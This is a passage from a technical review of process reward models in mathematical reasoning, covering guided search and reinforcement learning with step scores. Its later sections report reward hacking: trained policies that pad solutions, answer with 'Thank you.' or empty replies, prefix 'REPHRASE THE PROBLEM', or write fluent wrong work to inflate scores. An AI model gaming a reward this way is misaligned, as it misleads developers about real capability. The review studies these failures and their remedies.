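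This shows that the scores are not values, but not that they mislead a search. A PRM that judges correctness should give a sound first step a high score even if the policy will almost certainly fail later. And if the PRM overrates every prefix of a hard problem by 0.3, a search on that problem makes the same choices as it would without the error. Park and colleagues also pooled prefixes from all depths, so it is unclear whether early scores are worse.

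Such a test would be much more precise with more rollouts. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* reports 128 rollouts per step on MATH-500, which keeps the standard error of each success rate below 0.05. The PRM in that experiment predicted the success rates better as its training set grew, but this paper doesn't separate its results by depth either.

Some evidence suggests that PRMs score early steps less accurately even when they are not being tested on predicting the outcome. Song and colleagues found that several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, were better at detecting errors that came later in a solution, while commercial language models used as judges did about equally well at every position. The test compares scores with a fixed label for each step, so uncertainty about the final answer cannot explain the difference. *ReARTeR* (2025) reports a similar "early-step bias" but attributes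 it to greater uncertainty at the start of a solution. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the drop that Cinquin and colleagues found.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used rollouts to examine the scorer's choices of which prefixes to keep during beam search with two 7-billion-parameter policies. They counted a prefix as viable if at least one of 4 rollouts on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the problems that the search failed to solve, viable prefixes were available at some step, but the scorer ranked all of them too low to keep.

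Those percentages come from a search guided by an *outcome value model*, which estimates the chance of success from a prefix, but Yu and colleagues found related failures with a PRM. As the number of candidate first steps grew to 256, more problems had a viable candidate, but both scorers' choices improved little or got worse. This is better evidence of harmful step scores than a falling correlation, because the rollouts show that the right answer was still reachable. It probably overstates the harm somewhat, since a prefix that succeeded once in 16 attempts counted as viable even though dropping it made little difference.

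### When guided search has helped

Guided search helps most when the policy is weak. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time and cannot repair mistakes. A complete solution is correct only 11% of the time, and a sample of eight includes a correct one 60% of the time. A search that samples eight candidates per step and always recognizes a correct step would almost never fail. If the policy gets each step right 98% of the time, eight complete solutions almost always include a correct one, so guided search adds little.

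Two sets of experiments on MATH500 with the same Qwen PRM broadly fit this reasoning. Chatziveroglou ran the A*-based search, which caps the number of prefixes at each depth, and Park and colleagues ran beam search. The last two rows show policies that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

| Search | Policy | One attempt (%) | Best-of-64 (%) | Guided search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
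| A*-based | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.6 | 51.4 | 64.4 |
| A*-based | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 72.6 | 76.4 |
| A*-based | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| A*-based | Qwen3-8B | 79.6 | 89.4 | 88.2 |
| Beam | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Beam | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 |
| Beam | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| Beam | Qwen2.5, 7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.8 |
| Beam | R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 70.2 |
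| Beam | R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |

The weakest policy gained the most in both experiments, 13 points with the A*-based search and 6 with beam search. For the Qwen3 policies, Chatziveroglou's search was slightly less accurate than best-of-64 but used 27% to 31% fewer tokens. The search's success also shows that best-first search can do better than it did for Cinquin and colleagues if something forces it to move on to longer prefixes. On 100 of the problems, a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters guided the search much worse than the 7-billion-parameter PRM, and sampling more candidates did not make up for it.

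The beam search figures are less certain. To save computation, Park and colleagues consulted the PRM only every five steps and ran each search once. They also used a recalibrated PRM for the search but not for best-of-64. The 1.4-point lead for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy amounts to seven problems.

Other positive results used easier comparisons. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compares wider beam searches with a beam of one, which is a weaker baseline than best-of-N. When a PRM ranked the prefixes, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for a Mistral policy, from 59.2% to 65.4% for a Llama policy and from 71.7% to 75.1% for a Qwen policy. When the search instead ranked prefixes by the probability the policy assigned to them, the Qwen policy gained nothing and the other two lost 4 to 5 points. This suggests that the PRM's scores on unfinished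 solutions contained useful information that the policy's own probabilities lacked.

*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) splits each step into a plan and its execution and searches over the two separately, so that the search can keep a good plan despite an arithmetic error in its execution. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 61.0% to 72.6% as the token budget grew, while majority voting with similar budgets rose from 41.0% to 51.4%. The scorer had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the policy. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, accuracy reached only 65.6% at the largest budget. The paper did not test best-of-N with the same scorer, so some of the gain may come from having a larger model choose the answer.

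The clearest successes paired a fairly weak policy with a PRM of similar or larger size, usually on problems similar to the PRM's training data. Setlur and colleagues also used policies that are weak by current standards in their beam searches with process advantage verifiers. Cinquin and colleagues tested a less favorable case, in which the policy already solved most problems and specialized in the same subject as its PRM.

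### Larger budgets, harder problems and unfamiliar policies

Guided search does not reliably improve with more computation. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with *repeated sampling*, in which the policy writes complete solutions independently. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, PRM-guided beam search was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions, it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, it ended up nearly 30 points behind.

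The next table shows how many percentage points higher coverage is with the search than with repeated sampling at each difficulty level of MATH, using the DeepSeekMath policy.

| Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

With one solution, the search helped most on problems of medium difficulty. With 32, it did much more harm on the harder levels, partly because a long solution gives a search more chances to drop every viable prefix. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that, for greedy search, the probability of keeping a viable prefix throughout is the product of the probabilities of keeping one at each step.

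Coverage makes the losses look larger than they would be for a user who needs a single answer, because that user would still have to pick the right one from the independent solutions. Surviving prefixes in a beam also often share their early steps, so 32 solutions from a search are less varied than 32 independent ones, which tends to lower coverage. However, the search fell behind even though it used more computation per finished solution, generating about eight candidates for every prefix it kept.

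*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. With a large budget, MCTS was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting, while best-of-N did best under tight time limits. Part of the conflict may come from how the budgets were measured, because a time limit penalizes searches that must wait for scores after every step, while a limit on finished solutions does not. MCTS can also return to a prefix it passed over earlier, which the beam search of Yu and colleagues could not do.

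It is also unclear whether search is the right method for the hardest problems. In the experiment by Cinquin and colleagues, MCTS solved 15 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, compared with 9 for best-of-8. But best-of-8 was slightly ahead on the much larger OlympiadBench, at 48.4% to 47.9%, so the AIME result may be due to chance.

The match between PRM and policy also affects which method is best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MATH-500, and search did better than best-of-N for the small policies but worse for the large ones. In its comparison of PRMs, best-of-N usually beat search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, which the paper attributes to PRMs generalizing poorly to solutions by other policies. However, the 32-billion-parameter scorer in the dual-phase search guided other policies well even though it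 was trained on rollouts by two small ones.

The R1 policies are a more serious mismatch. They write long solutions with false starts and corrections, and they scored 12.2 and 3.6 points lower with beam search than with best-of-64. With ReasonEval, a different PRM, beam search reached only 35% and 48% on the first 100 problems of MATH500, although single attempts by the same policies averaged 67% and 76% on the full set. This is likely because the PRMs give low scores to exploratory steps that the policy would later have corrected.

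Park and colleagues also let the search sample fewer continuations when the predicted chance of success was high. With the Qwen PRM, this cut the number of continuations for the two R1 policies by about 60%. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% for one and from 82.8% to 87.4% for the other. For the other four policies, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that beam search hurt the R1 policies partly because it gave the PRM too many candidates to choose from.

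## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores

Beam search harmed the R1 policies less when the PRM chose from fewer candidates, since every extra candidate is another chance to find a step that the PRM overrates. Reinforcement learning produces far more candidates than a search does. It also trains the policy to produce more of whatever scored well.

### From a score to a change in the policy

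Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used a fairly typical setup. For each update, the policy writes eight solutions to each of 64 problems, and the PRM scores every step. The software then computes a *return* for each step. In the standard method, this is the step's own score plus the scores of all later steps:

G(t) = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the score of step t, and the discount factor γ ≤ 1 sets the weight of later steps. The software compares each return with a baseline computed from the other solutions to the same problem. The update makes steps with above-baseline returns more likely and the rest less likely. A small penalty helps keep the policy close to its starting point.

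Over 500 updates, the PRM scores about 256,000 solutions, and each update builds on the ones before it. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of worthless solution once in 10,000 attempts, and the PRM gives it a top score. In best-of-8, this kind of solution would appear on about one problem in 1,250. In training, it would appear about once every 20 updates at first, and each appearance would make it more common. If its odds grew by an average of 10% per update, it would make up more than half of all solutions after 100 updates.

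Error-finding tests are of little use for predicting what happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores. A PRM can do well on ProcessBench and still give high scores to text that models were unlikely to produce before this training.

Value estimates also go out of date as the policy changes, but this doesn't necessarily ruin training. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies with process advantage verifiers, the policies became better than their provers within a few updates, but the verifiers kept helping even though they stayed fixed.

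### Why adding up scores rewards padding

Adding up step scores can favor a longer solution that is less likely to be correct, even if every score is accurate. Ten steps at 0.90 add up to 9, while five steps at 0.95 add up to only 4.75. But if each score is the probability that a step is correct given the earlier ones, the longer solution has a 35% chance of being entirely correct, compared with 77% for the shorter one. Discounting later steps with γ = 0.9 narrows the gap, but the longer solution still scores higher, at 5.9 to 3.9.

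The flamingo solution shows the same problem with real scores. Its four step scores add up to 3.17 although its answer is wrong, while a flawless three-step solution could score at most 3.00.

There are several other ways to turn step scores into a total. The table applies them to the two solutions above, assuming both reach the right answer, and to a reply consisting of one harmless opening remark.

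| Rule for the total reward | Ten steps at 0.90 | Five steps at 0.95 | One opening remark at 1.00, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 9.00 | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| Sum of logarithms | −1.05 | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| Minimum score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sum of changes in score, starting from 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Sum of changes, with the true result as the last value | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

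The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of a step's score as a possible reward. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the policy can't raise its total reward by padding its answer with extra steps. But it can get a high total by writing as little as possible.

The last two rows use potential-based rewards, an idea that Setlur and colleagues take from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. The reward for each step is the change in a quantity called the potential. As with advantages, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added up, and a padding step that leaves the potential at 0.90 gets no reward.

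This cancellation works for any potential, including the scores of an inaccurate PRM. But if the last potential is itself a PRM score, the policy can still raise its total by stopping where the PRM scores its work too highly, as happens with the opening remark in the fourth row. In the last row, the final potential is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the policy can raise its total only by getting the answer right. Errors in the intermediate scores can slow training or send it in a bad direction for a while, but they don't change which solutions get the highest total.

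The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says such additions are meant to speed up learning without substantially changing which policy is best, but warns that each added reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. If the potential ends on the true result, the policy can't raise its total reward by exploiting the step scores. However, this requires knowing the answer to every training problem, and step scores would be most useful for problems whose answers nobody knows.

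### The policy that learned to rephrase

A policy rewarded for values instead of changes in value can earn reward by restating the problem. When Setlur and colleagues trained a policy with a strong prover's values added to the usual reward, it learned to begin every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM".

A solution that reached the right answer would have earned more reward, but the policy settled on the easy reward and did not find such a solution. The same thing happened in several training runs.

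The paper's main text describes these policies as only rephrasing the problems and failing to solve them. In all four examples in its appendix, however, the policy restates the problem in capital letters and then attempts it, and at least one attempt ends in the right answer.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally adds the step scores up. Cheng and colleagues propose using the minimum in training too. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero.

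They put this into practice by multiplying each score by a weight before the usual addition:

weight of step i = exp(−r(i)/T) / Σ exp(−r(j)/T), summing over all steps j

With T = 0.1, the value they used, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. In the flamingo solution, step 2 would get 99.9% of the weight, and the total would be about 0.19 instead of 3.17.

One of their training examples shows how summing step scores differs from taking the minimum. Asked to rotate a complex number around a point, the policy wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores and the wrong steps negative ones. With summation, the update made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. Many such updates teach a policy to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, all nine steps became less likely,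 and the probability of the first wrong step fell the most.

The full experiments used three Qwen2.5 policies, about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems and a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With summation, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average accuracy on five test sets had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, average accuracy rose to 49.3% without any check of the final answers. Training on final answers alone reached 48.3% and needed about three times as many updates as training with the minimum to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

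Using the minimum delayed the failure but did not prevent it. At update 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the policy, so it shows what a developer can gain by stopping training before the failure.

After this late failure, the policy replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step from left to right, using only the text so far, so it has no information about whether more steps will follow. A polite sentence can score high because it contains no mathematical error, and there are no later steps to lower the minimum score. The third row of the table above shows the same weakness.

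A third failure came from the baseline rather than the PRM. When the team computed the baseline per step, it penalized solutions with more steps. The policy learned to write each solution as a single step, which left the PRM with no individual steps to score. Computing the baseline per token removed this incentive.

### Scores near 1 with almost no right answers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a policy can exploit a PRM. The study tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM from the flamingo example and two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, another openly available PRM. The Skywork models estimate the probability of success, so a solution's score was the score of its last step. The Qwen model checks for mistakes, so a solution's score was its lowest step score.

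They first ran a test that involved no training, in which they edited solutions from ProcessBench and recorded how the scores changed. Four kinds of edit changed only the wording, and four damaged the link between the question and the reasoning. GPT-4o made the edits, and a second check removed those that didn't make the intended change. The table gives the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

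| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

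Changes in wording barely affected the scores, which is how a good scorer should behave. The penalties for damaged reasoning were uneven, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened when a solution was paired with an unrelated question. According to its text, the Skywork PRM reliably detects the mismatch, with most drops near 0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely misses it. But the average drop was larger for Qwen, and Skywork's average of 0.20 is far too small if most of its drops were near 0.8. It is therefore unclear which PRM detects the mismatch better, but on average both left much of the score intact.

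A small penalty is sometimes correct. In the paper's example of an unfounded assumption, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before. If the calculation doesn't use the assumption, the answer is still right, so a PRM that estimates the chance of success should lower its score little, if at all. A small penalty is harder to justify when the solution is paired with an unrelated question, because the solution then has almost no chance of being right and includes reasoning about objects that aren't in the question.

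In a separate test, an automated search for high-scoring token sequences raised the smaller Skywork PRM's scores on flawed solutions above 0.9, while the Qwen PRM resisted the same attack.

The training experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, and the PRM's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3% to 4%, about one problem out of 30. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked like competent mathematics but were wrong.

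With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The step scores were already combined by taking their minimum, so this is the same failure that Cheng and colleagues found, but it happened much sooner.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the Skywork policy's higher score came from style by rephrasing its solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The policy had not trained on these problems.

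| Solutions to 2025 AIME problems | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The same kind of edit had lowered scores by only about 0.02 in the first experiment, though that experiment used the larger Skywork PRM. The trained policy had apparently learned wordings that raised the PRM's score and rarely appear in ordinary solutions.

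The other 57% remained after the rephrasing, and the paper calls it the content component. It doesn't show that the reasoning improved by that much, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero and a paraphrase keeps many features unrelated to correctness, such as the number of steps, the choice of method and a confident conclusion.

### Are PRMs only judging fluency?

From these results, Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The Skywork training run partly supports this, because a PRM that estimates the chance of success should have kept giving near-zero scores to a policy that almost never succeeded, however fluent its output was.

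The claim fits the Qwen PRM poorly. Changing the numbers in the question left the solution just as fluent but lowered the Qwen PRM's score by an average of 0.85. The sentence that ended its training run was also free of mistakes, so a score of 1.0 was correct for that step. The fault was in the reward, which depended only on avoiding mistakes, whether or not the step got closer to an answer.

The training test was also close to the worst case for a PRM. The policy was small and could solve hardly any of the problems, so it wrote almost no correct solutions for the PRM to reward, and any large rise in the score had to come from something other than correct solutions. The training run gave no reward for right answers, and its Skywork PRM was the smaller version, which had also been the easiest to fool with optimized tokens. The policies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments could already solve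 many of the problems, and they improved considerably before they began to exploit the scores.

Training can fail because the problems are too hard, even without a faulty PRM. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through a network. The network has ten branches of ten nodes leading out from a center, and the model has to write out the branch that ends at a given node. It never succeeded at the start, so it learned nothing from a reward given only for success.

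Prakash and Buvanesh added rewards for progress, which they measured using rollouts from a prover instead of a learned scorer. One prover solved 65% of the problems and another 85%, and 50% to 60% of the policy's steps earned a non-zero progress reward early in training. The policy still never solved a problem, and it often repeated the same characters until it reached the output limit. They suspect that the provers worked too differently from the policy. The same kind of reward worked on a much easier version of the task, which the policy solved about 20% of the time before training.

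Mixing in easier networks, with five branches of five nodes each, did help. Rewarded only for right answers, the policy learned these first and then the original task. When the easier networks had only two branches, or branches of only two nodes, the policy learned shortcuts that did not carry over to the original task.

This makes the AIME experiment weaker evidence about accuracy, because the policy might have failed to learn those problems even with perfect step rewards. It does not explain why the PRM's scores rose so high, which is still a fault in the scores or in how the training used them.

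### How the labels affect the failure

Gadetsky and colleagues tested whether how a PRM is trained affects how policies exploit it. They compared their unsupervised PRM, which learns without step labels or final answers, with a supervised PRM built on the same language model and trained on the same solutions with human labels. They used each PRM as the reward in Cheng and colleagues' minimum-based method, with three runs for each combination of policy and reward.

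When the supervised PRM was the only reward, training collapsed in fewer than 50 updates for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies, which this PRM scored at about 0.65. One policy later switched from blank replies to continuing the instructions, for example by adding a reminder to define variables clearly.

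Neither mathematics policy showed any sign of reward hacking by the end of training with the unsupervised PRM. The smaller one averaged 47% on three test sets, compared with 43% after training on right answers alone, and the larger one averaged 54%, compared with 53%. These runs are a counterexample, at least over 532 updates, to Cheng and colleagues' claim that hacking is inevitable when the PRM is the only reward.

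The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B policy did learn to exploit the unsupervised PRM after about 100 updates, though its replies were still relevant. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly explained that there are two cases, wrote down both equations and stopped. The PRM gave this reply 0.99. The score is again defensible as a judgment of correctness because the opening step was sound, but the total again included no penalty for leaving the problem unsolved.

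To find the cause, the team trained another PRM with the same supervised method as the first, but on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, the policy stopped giving empty replies and instead wrote a complete solution as one long step, with a correct answer in the paper's example. Since the training method was the same, the difference must come from the labels. It is still unknown why the PRM trained on human labels scored empty replies so highly. Annotators judged only real attempts at a solution, which may be part of the reason but can't be all of it, because the unsupervised PRM was trained on the same attempts.

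A developer can easily spot these failures and stop the run without knowing the correct answers, because the score jumps, the replies become much shorter and the policy moves abruptly away from its starting point. The elaborate wrong solutions that the Skywork PRM encouraged would be harder to catch this way because they look like ordinary work.

### Adding checks of the final answer

The most common remedy is to combine step scores with a reward for correct answers. Cheng and colleagues added this reward on a random tenth of the training problems and used the PRM alone for the rest.

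| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Right answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, plus answers for 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The combination had the best average accuracy for all three policies, and training stayed stable. The mathematics 7B model had the highest average, 53.3%, which is 5 points above training on right answers alone. That lead calls for some caution because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a small competition set on which accuracy went from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four sets, the lead averages less than 1 point. For the other two policies, the lead is still more than 3 points without AMC23.

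Gadetsky and colleagues used the same proportion of checked answers but could not reproduce the protection. With their supervised PRM, all three policies still exploited the scores, and the smallest did so earlier with the checks than without them. They suggest that checking a larger share of problems, or giving the checks more weight, might help.

Checking answers on a tenth of the problems may be too little. If a right answer earns 1 point on those problems, the checks add at most 0.10 to the average reward. Empty replies that the PRM scores at 0.65 would still earn more than real attempts whose weakest step scores 0.50, since those attempts would average only 0.60 even if they were always right. Whether the checks are enough depends on how much the PRM overrates empty replies, which may differ between the two teams' PRMs.

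Checking the final answer can also reward bad solutions. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in one run, the policy began to write long, highly repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer. The checker approved them, and training collapsed within five updates of their first appearance. Giving zero reward to solutions flagged by a repetition detector did not help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. The PRM might have caught these solutions if its training data had contained similar ones.

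Setlur's process advantage verifiers are also used with an outcome reward, and their gains came from that combination. PRIME (2025) derives step rewards from a model trained only on final answers. According to Cheng and colleagues, PRIME still relies heavily on answer checks during training. A policy trained with PRIME from the same 7B mathematics model averaged 48.9% on their five test sets, about the same as the 48.0% and 48.3% from two versions of training on right answers alone. The comparison is rough because the training data differed.

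*Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that when a reward combines step scores with an answer check, the two signals can conflict and their relative weights are hard to set. For example, if a policy makes a mistake and then corrects it, the solution passes the answer check but gets a low score under a minimum over step scores.

### Whether reasoning models are trained with PRMs

The best-known open reasoning models learned mainly from outcome rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by comparing its final answers with known ones, and its report on R1 lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite that report for one of the main objections to PRMs, that a policy can learn to exploit a reward from a neural network. Checking answers is also much simpler, since it needs no step labels and no second large model running during training.

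Outcome rewards were still the norm in May 2026, when Gadetsky and colleagues wrote that most popular frameworks give one reward for a whole response. This describes published methods, and the largest companies may use step scores in ways they have not disclosed. Nearly all the experiments above used policies with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so they give little direct evidence about training the largest models.

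Training on outcomes alone also has a drawback. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to difficult science questions by shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking that it fits instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures that outcome rewards encourage this because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation, and more than giving up. It proposes penalizing the process as well as the outcome, but leaves testing this in a controlled training experiment to future work.

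## Attempts to make the scores more trustworthy

Researchers have tried to improve step scores by cleaning the PRMs' training labels and by changing the PRMs themselves. Some PRMs write out a check of each step before scoring it, and some report how uncertain their scores are. In adversarial training, a PRM learns to catch mistakes that a second model generates. Conditional Reward Modeling uses the rules of probability to link each step score to the final outcome. Researchers have used scores from the last two methods to train policies, but the evidence for written checks and uncertainty estimates comes from fixed benchmarks.

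### Writing out a check before judging

An ordinary PRM computes its score in a single pass. A *generative* PRM first writes an analysis of the step and then gives a verdict of "yes" or "no". Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write an analysis of each step before scoring it. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write four analyses for each example from the human-labeled PRM800K. They kept the analyses whose verdicts matched the human labels and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. A second round of training taught the model to prefer analyses that led to correct verdicts. Each analysis covers the earlier steps, where the current step's data comes from, whether the step fits the previous reasoning and whether its calculations are correct. By default, the model writes ten analyses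 per step and averages their scores.

R-PRM reached an average F1 of 70.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K without written analyses. R-PRM found more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, it located the first error in 60% of flawed solutions, compared with 36% for the Qwen PRM, but accepted only 68% of correct solutions, compared with 87%.

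In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added code to the written check. Their model writes an analysis of the step and a short Python script to test it, then reads the script's output before giving a verdict. The table shows ProcessBench results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| What the scorer does at each step | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Gives a verdict with no written check | 60.0 |
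| Writes one full check | 75.2 |
| Writes eight analyses, no code | 79.3 |
| Writes eight analyses with code, but doesn't run it | 79.9 |
| Writes eight full checks and runs the code | 80.5 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the written analysis, and running code adds little. With eight checks, this model beats the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 78.3. It was trained on only 23,000 examples, but producing them required 32 to 128 rollouts per step and a 32-billion-parameter model to write the analyses.

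These results show that generative PRMs are better at judging correctness. A written check can catch a wrong calculation or a contradiction that a single pass misses, but it can't catch a mistake that the model consistently accepts. It also doesn't measure how often a particular policy would reach a correct answer from that step, so it may not improve a value estimate.

Best-of-N results are consistent with this limit. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had several PRMs choose among the same solutions to MATH500 problems. With 16 candidates per problem, R-PRM picked a right answer for 51.2% of problems and GenPRM for 55.2%. An ordinary PRM with only 3 billion parameters, trained on the Math-Shepherd data, also reached 55.2%. With eight candidates, the ordinary PRM beat both by more than 3 percentage points.

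Written checks also take a lot of compute. When She and colleagues used R-PRM to guide a greedy search, the policy generated eight candidates for each step. At ten analyses per candidate, a ten-step solution requires 800 analyses. Majority voting over eight ten-step solutions also requires the policy to generate 80 steps, but it requires no analyses.

The search averaged 49.4% on six test sets, compared with 48.0% for majority voting. This lead came entirely from the small AMC23 set. On the other five, majority voting was ahead by about a point.

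Zhao and colleagues compared accuracy with the number of tokens generated, also on AMC23. Sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better with a small token budget, while using the tokens for GenPRM's checks worked better with a large one. The policy can also use GenPRM's written analyses to revise its solution. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, accuracy kept improving over repeated rounds of revision.

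### Reporting how uncertain a score is

A prefix with one successful rollout out of two and a prefix with 50 out of 100 both get a soft label of 0.50, but the second label is far more precise. A *Beta distribution* can represent the difference. It assigns a probability to every possible value between 0 and 1, and two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape:

mean μ = α / (α + β)

concentration κ = α + β

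standard deviation σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Both α and β start at 1, which treats all values as equally likely before any rollouts. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. One success in two rollouts gives α = β = 2, and 50 in 100 gives α = β = 51.

| Successes | Mean | Standard deviation | Range covering the middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
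| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

BetaPRM, from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, predicts a mean and a concentration from the text of a prefix, so it needs no rollouts when in use. In training, it learns to give a high probability to the number of successes observed, K out of N:

P(K) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

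Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K rollouts from N, and B is the Beta function.

BetaPRM learns confidence from how widely success counts vary among prefixes it represents similarly, not from the number of rollouts, which was 16 for every training prefix. Suppose two groups of such prefixes each average eight successes. In the first, every prefix has a value of 0.50, so most counts are fairly close to eight. In the second, half the prefixes have a value of 0.10 and half 0.90, so most counts are near two or 14. An ordinary PRM would learn to score both groups 0.50. BetaPRM would learn the same mean for both, but a much lower concentration for the second.

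Its training also penalizes high concentration when the predicted mean differs from the observed success rate. Even a correct prediction of 0.50 will differ from the success rate across 16 rollouts by about 0.10 on average, so sampling noise also lowers the reported confidence.

Uncertainty learned this way cannot be used to detect a bias that all the rollouts share. If a policy reaches the right answer after a wrong step in 70 of 100 rollouts, the distribution over its success rate has a mean of about 0.70 and a standard deviation below 0.05. More rollouts would narrow the distribution, but the step would still be wrong. High confidence means only that new rollouts from the same policy would probably succeed at a similar rate, not that the step is correct or that another policy would do equally well.

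Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on problems that include images. When choosing among 16 solutions, it beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model it was built on. The selection rule subtracted a penalty for highly uncertain steps from the average step score. BetaPRM found errors about as well as the ordinary PRM, with differences of at most 1.2 points in either direction. Its benefit therefore seems to be mainly more cautious selection, though the mean score it predicts for each step may also be a somewhat better value estimate.

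### Deciding when to stop sampling

A search can use the uncertainty in the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. Li and colleagues first have the policy write a small batch of solutions. They compute each solution's lower and upper bounds by subtracting a multiple of its average uncertainty from its score and adding the same multiple to it. They stop sampling if the highest-scoring solution's lower bound is above every other solution's upper bound.

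Suppose the leader scores 0.80 and its closest rival 0.65, each with a margin of 0.05. The leader's lower bound is 0.75 and the rival's upper bound is 0.70, so the search stops. If the rival's margin were 0.15, its upper bound would be 0.80 and the search would continue.

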